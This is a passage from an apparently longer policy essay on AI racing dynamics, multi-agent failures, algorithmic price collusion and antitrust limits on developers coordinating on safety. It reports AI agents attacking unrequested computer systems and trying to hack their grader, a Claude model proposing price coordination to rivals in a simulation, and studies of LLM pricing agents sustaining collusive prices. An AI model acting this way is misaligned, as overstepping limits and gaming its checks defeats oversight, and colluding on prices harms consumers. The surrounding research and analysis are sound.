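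Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability $p$, it should do the same when

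$$10p \ge 2p + (1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Very little trust is enough, and inspections to check on the other side wouldn't have to be perfect.

The result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that China would not race before holding back itself. If it were 12, the United States would race whatever China did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would race and end up with 1 each. The argument therefore works only if leaders believe that even winning the race would be disastrous. A government confident that it could control its AI and avoid a war would assign a much higher payoff to racing alone.

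Distrust can also make racing look sensible to a government that knows racing is dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. China could reason the same way, and both would then race because each expected the other to.

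Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also name three dangers: losing to a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. They doubt that the race between countries has begun. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China did not publicly appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States had also allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. But they warn that talk of a race could start one by persuading China that it has to compete. In the trust dilemma, such talk lowers $p$.

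The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent. Adding more developers raises that chance even if none of them is in a hurry.

### A race to the top

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the press. Companies can also adopt safety methods that a competitor has published.

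His account comes from long experience, but he runs one of the competitors and wants people to believe that its strategy works. Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring mechanism but suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice partly because they know Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

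The mechanism also works only for practices that outsiders can see. Forethought makes a similar point about customers, who reward a safer system only if they want one and can recognise it. A job applicant can find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but can't easily learn whether engineers shortened those tests to meet a release date. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which would make more of this work visible.

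Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and doesn't think a race to the top removes it. He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, since a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore leading its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks the practices are still far too weak to make this worthwhile.

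A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends the strategy with rough numbers. If advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent when somebody else builds it, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The argument is reasonable for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals. But a less careful developer can believe the same about itself, and if every developer believes it, none will stop.

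Many employees agree that stopping alone is difficult. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Employees who chose to sign may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, they work at the companies making the decisions, and they include Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who helped found OpenAI. The statement is better evidence of the pressure to move fast than of how carefully companies test their models.

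### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its *alignment*, meaning that the model does what people intend. No safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

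The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called the initial public offering the largest on record. Ordinary shareholders who disliked the delay could do little about it because, under the share structure Lichtenberg described, a separate trust elects most of the board and the founders have just over half the votes on almost everything else. When control is separated from ownership, a company's leaders can lose little by misusing its AI, but also little by being careful with it.

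Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would seem to have given up half its lead. But Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay holds up one training run while research continues.

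Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei has suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such waits would achieve more if developers kept to them as AI took over the research.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
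| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

*Medians from Lifland, who stresses that the longer waits have very uncertain effects.*

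Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

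Even a short delay to dangerous capabilities can be useful. Anthropic has six more weeks to improve its security before there is a new model to steal, and the staff who changed jobs may do useful work for years. These benefits don't appear in an estimate of when AI will reach a certain level.

But the small estimate makes the delay weaker evidence that competition allows restraint. If Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, it has given up far less than half its lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a bold pretence.

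It also isn't clear that rivals will follow. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September call for a slower pace. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would commit to. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei runs the company that was winning. A leader gives up little by proposing that everyone slow down, since it would keep its place if they all agreed.

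So the events of 2026 fit both kinds of race. Competition seems to have made companies reluctant to slow down alone, while giving them some reason to copy safety practices that recruits and customers can see. To learn whether competition has raised or lowered total safety effort, we would need to know what the same companies would have done without rivals. A company might run twice as many safety tests as it did two years ago and still run fewer than it would if nobody were close behind. We would learn more if a developer accepted a delay long enough for its competitors to overtake it, and they had to decide whether to do so or wait.

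## What goes wrong when many AI systems pursue separate objectives?

Even if every developer took every precaution and every AI system did exactly what its user asked, the combined effects of their interactions could still harm people. Testing each system separately would probably miss this.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, AI systems share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In *conflict*, they have different goals and fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, they cooperate when people need them to compete.

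The report's example of miscoordination is an experiment with simulated cars. The researchers trained one language model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull to the left, following Indian rules. Both maneuvers were meant to let the ambulance through, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in two of 40. A traffic law can solve this problem without a planner, because which side drivers choose matters much less than whether they all choose the same one.

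Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they took too much. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource going only 54 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but more intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to take more.

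### A table at every restaurant

Hammond and colleagues mention an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose 100 people in a town have such assistants. An extra booking is worth $4 to the user but costs the restaurant $10, because the table stays empty. Restaurants recover the $10 by charging each of the 100 diners 10 cents more.

If each assistant makes three extra bookings, its diner gains 12 dollars' worth of choice. But the 300 extra bookings cost 3,000 dollars, or 30 dollars per diner, so each diner ends up 18 dollars worse off.

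| What the assistants do | Result for one user |
|---|---|
| Nobody's makes extra bookings | 0 |
| Only hers does | +11.70 |
| Everybody's does | −18.00 |
| Everybody's does except hers | −29.70 |

*Dollars per evening, with invented figures.*

Her assistant serves her best by making the extra bookings, whatever the other assistants do. No assistant has malfunctioned or disobeyed its user, and nobody has captured one.

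The number of providers matters because it affects the share of diners each one serves. A provider that sets one rule for all its assistants might consider what the bookings cost its users as a group. If it serves a fifth of the diners, each booking costs its users 2 dollars in total and is worth 4 dollars, so it allows the bookings. If it serves half, the cost rises to 5 dollars and it would do better to forbid them. But then any of its users could gain 11.70 dollars an evening by switching to a provider that still allowed them. Users' freedom to switch limits what a captor can take, but it also means that a provider can lose users by forbidding the bookings.

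Max, Parson's AI planner, could solve the problem by charging about 10 dollars for every table left empty. Assistants would book a second table only for users who valued it at more than that. Each diner's assistant could compare the charge with the value she placed on a second table, so Max would not need that information. It would need the cost of an empty table, which might be 40 dollars on a Saturday and nothing on a wet Tuesday. If it set the charge at 3 dollars, the extra bookings would continue. If the restaurants received the money, they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

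People would also respond to the charge. An assistant might resell the table, or the restaurant might overbook because it expected cancellations. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three reservation systems make phantom bookings and restaurants overbook in response, until fully booked restaurants have empty tables. The paper argues that no planner can learn from past data how people will respond to a system that has never existed, especially if they are trying to anticipate what it will do. Max could still adjust its charge every week, which might be good enough for restaurants but not for decisions that are hard to reverse.

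### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Much of the research on collusion among AI agents builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its experiments, simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every possible price in every situation. They usually chose the price with the highest score, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the scores according to the profit they made. They knew nothing about the market at the start and could not communicate. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

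The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. That punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose but was still substantial with three or four.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. If they set one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, so they posed little threat to a shopkeeper.

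Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding, and the agents could see each other's prices but could not talk. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

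The agents also kept written plans, some of which mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether these statements affected prices, the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and the agent then charged substantially more. Agents running the newer GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level.

### When collusion breaks down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number and type of competing agents, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent "patient" by telling it to maximise profit over a long period.

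| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

*Results from Keppo and colleagues.*

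Going from two agents to five almost eliminated the price increase, though three agents charged more than two. Most differences between agents also lowered prices, but a difference in size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. These results are encouraging for the use of many AI systems, provided the systems actually compete in the same market. But differences between agents can cause harm in other settings, as when a difference in training made the simulated cars block the ambulance.

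How a seller uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which two firms sold identical goods and the cheaper firm got every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Pairs of models that saw only summaries and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

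High prices also don't prove that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. Of nine models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. The others had often reached high prices by following crude rules, such as staying near a familiar number whatever the currency.

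Tran and Yu then trained small models against different rivals. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but did not punish anyone who undercut it. A model trained against a rival that kept undercutting learned to match the cuts. When each played against a copy of itself, both could earn the same high profits, but only the second could enforce them, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. A newcomer can win customers by undercutting firms that don't respond, but has little reason to try if they match every cut.

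Collusion also happens outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. According to Keppo and colleagues, the research on these stations found an increase only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

AI agents that can talk to each other may also collude openly. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, had proposed common prices to its rivals. The model later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked", as quoted in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

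### How collusion restores the prize

Collusion harms users and weakens the case for splitting a planner. In the earlier subscription example, competition among five firms eliminated almost two-thirds of what a monopolist would earn. If the firms' pricing agents learned to charge the monopoly price, the firms would recover that money without merging, and users would lose as much as they would under a monopoly.

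Each firm would then be worth about $56 million a month to whoever controlled it, up from $20 million. Groups competing for control of the five firms would spend as much in total as they would to control a monopolist.

The same thing can happen when controllers take something other than money. If two captured systems both start taking more from their users, users gain nothing by switching between them. Agents can also divide up customers, leaving each customer with only one seller. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models divided the market between them when choosing how much of several goods to sell.

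Collusion on price would not restore every benefit of capture. A politician who wants assistants to favour him would gain nothing from higher subscription prices. He would still have to influence each assistant separately, or influence something they all share.

### Losing influence without a captor

Somebody profits from a captured system or a cartel, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody sought power over them.

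They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and keep things running. An institution that neglects people therefore usually harms itself. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy.

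If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less, and people would have less money and bargaining power to influence institutions. Competition would speed up the change. A bank that had a person check every loan might lose business to one that let AI decide in seconds. Its managers might prefer to keep the person, but they would have to match their rival or shrink.

Suppose a ruler like Olson's warlord collects a third of national income and can spend 10 million dollars on schools. If the schools raise wages by 40 million, he gets back 13 million, so he builds them even if he is selfish. If AI does most of the work and the schools raise wages by only 6 million, he gets back 2 million and doesn't build them. A democratic government might build them anyway because voters want them. But Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little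 incentive to keep representing its citizens.

Problems in one institution could also spread to others. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder to protect the remaining workers. People might not notice how much influence they were losing, because they could become richer at the same time. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some could no longer afford necessities.

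This is a forecast, and by the paper's own account labour's share of American income has been stable for more than a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The outcome would be much less certain if voters could stop or slow that progress once they saw where it was leading. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this, since the same pressures would already be acting on their governments and opinions.

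A single planner could resist the competitive pressure, because no rival would replace it if keeping people in charge made it less efficient. But it would not need people's work either, so their welfare would depend on its objective and on whoever controlled that objective. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about unrestrained competition, but a weaker reason to prefer a planner that someone might capture.

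### The planner has no backup

Defenders of a single system say that having many creates more ways to fail. Trivedi and colleagues accept that many systems can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom, but they object to comparing a well-designed single system with a poorly understood group of systems. They argue that a single system would also have to deal with people, firms and institutions that change their behaviour in response to it. They call AI "solipsistic" if its developers treat the rest of the world as fixed.

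In one example, junior radiologists learn from an AI's notes on scans, while senior ones get less practice at reading scans without AI. The doctors become more likely to miss the same errors as the AI, and the AI then learns from their agreement. One AI system is enough to cause this problem.

They also argue that a single system is a single point of failure, because if its objective is slightly wrong, no independent system can reveal the mistake or take over. How much a backup helps depends on whom a mistake harms. Suppose any system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. With one planner, that is the chance of a flaw that affects everyone. With five independent systems, each serving a fifth of the population, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 41 per cent, but the chance that they all do is only 1 in 100,000.

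The average share of people with a flawed system is 10 per cent with one AI system or five. If the flaw is bad pension advice, five systems are better, because people can compare the advice and switch. If one flawed system could shut down the whole country's electricity, five are worse, because the chance of a blackout rises from 10 to 41 per cent. If all five learned the same mistake from the same data, switching to another system gives little protection.

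### Rules for many agents

Societies already use law and institutions to manage millions of firms with conflicting interests, and they might manage AI agents in much the same way. For example, the restaurants could charge a deposit that diners lose if they don't turn up. That would do much of what Max's charge does, and each restaurant could set the amount based on what it knows an empty table costs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explores how to adapt methods used against human cartels to AI systems.

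Not all of those methods will transfer easily. Competition law mainly targets agreements, and two pricing agents that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member to confess, but a manager whose software learned to collude may have nothing to confess. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a United States Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so prosecutors may still hold the company responsible.

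Regulators could instead change the conditions that make collusion easy. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the price increase fell from 22 to 7 per cent when one of two agents had less market data, which supports limiting the data that competitors share. If a company had to provide a copy of its pricing agent, a regulator could also use Tran and Yu's method to test how the agent responds to a price cut.

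Trivedi and colleagues doubt that outside rules will be enough, because a capable AI system can look for loopholes faster than regulators can close them. They point out that governments relied on seat belts and mandatory trials of new medicines before sale, as well as lawsuits, to make cars and medicines safe. Similarly, before releasing an AI system, developers might have to test it among other agents that adapt to it.

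Such rules need regulators, whom companies will try to capture. But capturing an official who decides which petrol stations may see one another's prices is worth much less than capturing someone who sets the objective for a whole economy.

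## Can rival developers coordinate on safety without forming a cartel?

Rival AI developers can share safety methods and hire outside auditors without forming a cartel. An agreement to slow down is much harder to distinguish from a cartel. A joint limit on speed could make a race safer for everyone, but competitors who jointly limit what they offer usually earn more at their customers' expense.

In the earlier market, five developers each earn 4 billion dollars a year and spend all of it on staying at the frontier. Suppose they agree to train new models half as often, which halves that cost. They keep their revenue because users have no better model to switch to. Each developer saves 2 billion, so the agreement creates rents of 10 billion a year while users wait longer for improvements. It might also prevent a disaster that would cost far more. But the agreement would be just as profitable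 if there were no danger, so the developers' willingness to sign it is weak evidence that it would make anyone safer.

### What a common authority costs

Governments face a similar choice when one region's decisions harm another. *Fiscal Federalism and Electoral Accountability* (Aidt and Dutta, 2010) compares two regions that each elect their own politician with two regions that share one. For example, each region might want power stations whose smoke drifts across the border. Every politician wants to keep the tax money for himself, but voters re-elect him only if he gives them at least what they demanded in advance.

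A regional politician who raises $R$ in taxes can keep all of it once and lose office, or he can meet the voters' demands and keep a smaller rent $r$ in every period. If $\delta$ is his patience, as in Thompson's model, the two plans are equally good when $r/(1-\delta) = R$. Voters can therefore hold him to

$$r = (1-\delta)R.$$

With a patience of 0.8, a politician who raises 10 million dollars keeps 2 million, and two such politicians keep 4 million between them.

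A politician shared by two regions has a reason to limit the smoke from power stations, since he wants votes on both sides of the border. But he doesn't know which region's voters will turn out in larger numbers, so he could also please one region, ignore the other and hope he chose the larger group. Smoke makes this gamble more tempting because each power station he builds for one region annoys the other, so pleasing both together costs him more than the total cost of pleasing each separately. To keep him from gambling, voters in both regions have to demand less, so he keeps more for himself.

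Suppose each dollar of benefit from a region's power stations does $\gamma$ dollars of harm next door. For two equal regions, the paper's formulas imply that limiting the smoke is worth $2\gamma^2$, while the shared politician takes an extra rent of $2\gamma(1-\delta)(2-\gamma)$. Voters come out ahead only if the gain is larger than the extra rent, which means

$$\gamma > \frac{2(1-\delta)}{2-\delta}.$$

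| Harm next door per dollar of benefit | Gain from limiting the harm | Extra rent | Net result for voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.38 | +0.90 |

*Totals for both regions in the model's units of money, with a patience of 0.8.*

A common authority is not worthwhile when spillovers are weak, because the gain grows with the square of the harm, while the extra rent the politician takes grows at most in proportion to it. Centralisation helps voters at lower levels of harm when the politician is more patient. With a patience of 0.8, the harm must exceed a third of the benefit, and with a patience of 0.5, it must exceed two-thirds. If the spillover is a benefit, as with vaccination, the shared politician takes no extra rent, though one region may still get most of the gain.

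Like the smoke, an unsafe AI system can harm people who never chose it. The model therefore supports common rules for dangers that spread widely, such as an AI that breaks into other companies' computers, but not for things such as how politely an assistant declines a request.

In Aidt and Dutta's model, if each regional politician has an even chance of getting the shared job, both prefer to merge whenever there is any harm to limit, even when merging leaves voters worse off. The chief executives of rival AI companies might likewise favour a common rule whether or not it was good for the public.

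### Amodei's plan and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. He was worried about the acceleration of AI research and about a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. He proposed three steps.

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
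- *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The second step raises the cartel problem. Amodei admitted that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government could issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working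 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. The case is narrow because the plaintiffs accept that any developer may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

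Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. A developer that asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore be supplying evidence against itself. But a chief executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't obviously promised to do anything. The several weeks of joint work may matter more, depending on whether the companies discussed how to test models or how fast to build them.

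The plaintiffs want a court order against the arrangement and three times their losses. In the earlier example of 100 million subscriptions at 10 dollars a month, users pay 12 billion dollars a year. If a slowdown made the service 5 per cent less valuable for a year, users would lose 600 million dollars, and the companies could owe 1.8 billion. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### "Moat-digging"

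According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law (the American name for competition law) so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The "moat" in the title is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, had made the same objection on 15 September, in what he said was his personal opinion. He argued that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for "barriers to entry" that protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would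 agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But no exemption was in force when the subscribers sued, and lawyers were still debating in November whether there should be one.

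Law360 describes a broad exemption, while Amodei had publicly suggested a narrow waiver, and the two could differ greatly in value. Permission to discuss how to detect a deceptive model would be worth little to a cartel. In the five-developer example, permission to halve the pace of training would be worth 10 billion dollars a year, whatever its effect on safety.

### What would a court ask?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts assessing a joint pause in AI development would first ask whether the developers had agreed at all. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay carries little risk of violating this ban.

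Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. A pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because developers would be promising not to build or release products.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided that competition gives better results, so a profession could not justify restricting competition by calling it dangerous. AI may differ because a catastrophe would harm many people who never bought the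 product, but a court might not accept the distinction, since a collapsing bridge can also harm people who had no part in the contract.

The legal risk also depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models, until they have all dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several ways to arrange this.

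| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Rivals can carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High | A court may condemn it outright |
| A law requires developers to pause | Low | Congress would have to pass it |

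Developers need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but these also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that they made an agreement. A vague understanding would be safer in court but easier to break.

### Does the law need to change?

Some lawyers think existing law leaves developers enough room to coordinate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already use several legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, takes a similar approach in a comment to the Justice Department and the FTC, which opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors in February 2026. It says the question is whether cooperation is likely to hurt consumers, such as by restricting output or suppressing innovation,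 and notes that much cooperation in AI may help competition. A shared method for catching a deceptive model would probably pass that test, but a shared release schedule probably wouldn't.

Others want clearer guidance from the agencies. This was the most common answer when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several experts suggested that developers describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure known as a business review. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it would be a mistake for agencies to weigh lost competition against safety at all, because they would then have to weigh every other social goal that somebody raised.

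But a promise from the Justice Department doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented the Buist case.

The argument for an antitrust exemption starts from this uncertainty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. In a later article for Lawfare, he suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. He doesn't want a general exemption, and thinks the cleanest way to arrange a pause would be a law requiring it, since developers who obey a law are not conspiring.

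Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own structure for safety talks in the meantime. Whether they are right about the motives does not determine whether some legal protection is desirable.

The case for protecting developers from antitrust lawsuits seems strongest for sharing safety methods and incident reports, because sharing them creates hardly any excess profit and fear of a lawsuit could easily prevent it. The case seems weakest when developers agree among themselves to limit progress. If such limits are necessary, the profits they create are a good reason to have somebody else set them.

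### The White House Accord

The administration chose a different approach on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but does not specify any. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

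Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the commitments.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
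| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies share these duties but remain separate. Each keeps its own team and can build and sell what it likes, so the Accord does little to raise prices or reduce output. Users can still switch companies, and outsiders may be able to see if one company's audits find far more problems than another's. Aidt and Dutta note that voters can no longer make this kind of comparison when a single authority takes over.

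But the Accord may do equally little to slow a race. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could each set a different, low minimum. The commitments remain voluntary, and the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and receive the report after releasing its next two models.

### Who would capture the auditors?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI audits, which gives her both experience and an interest in rules that favour established firms. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without a credible market for audits, auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't.

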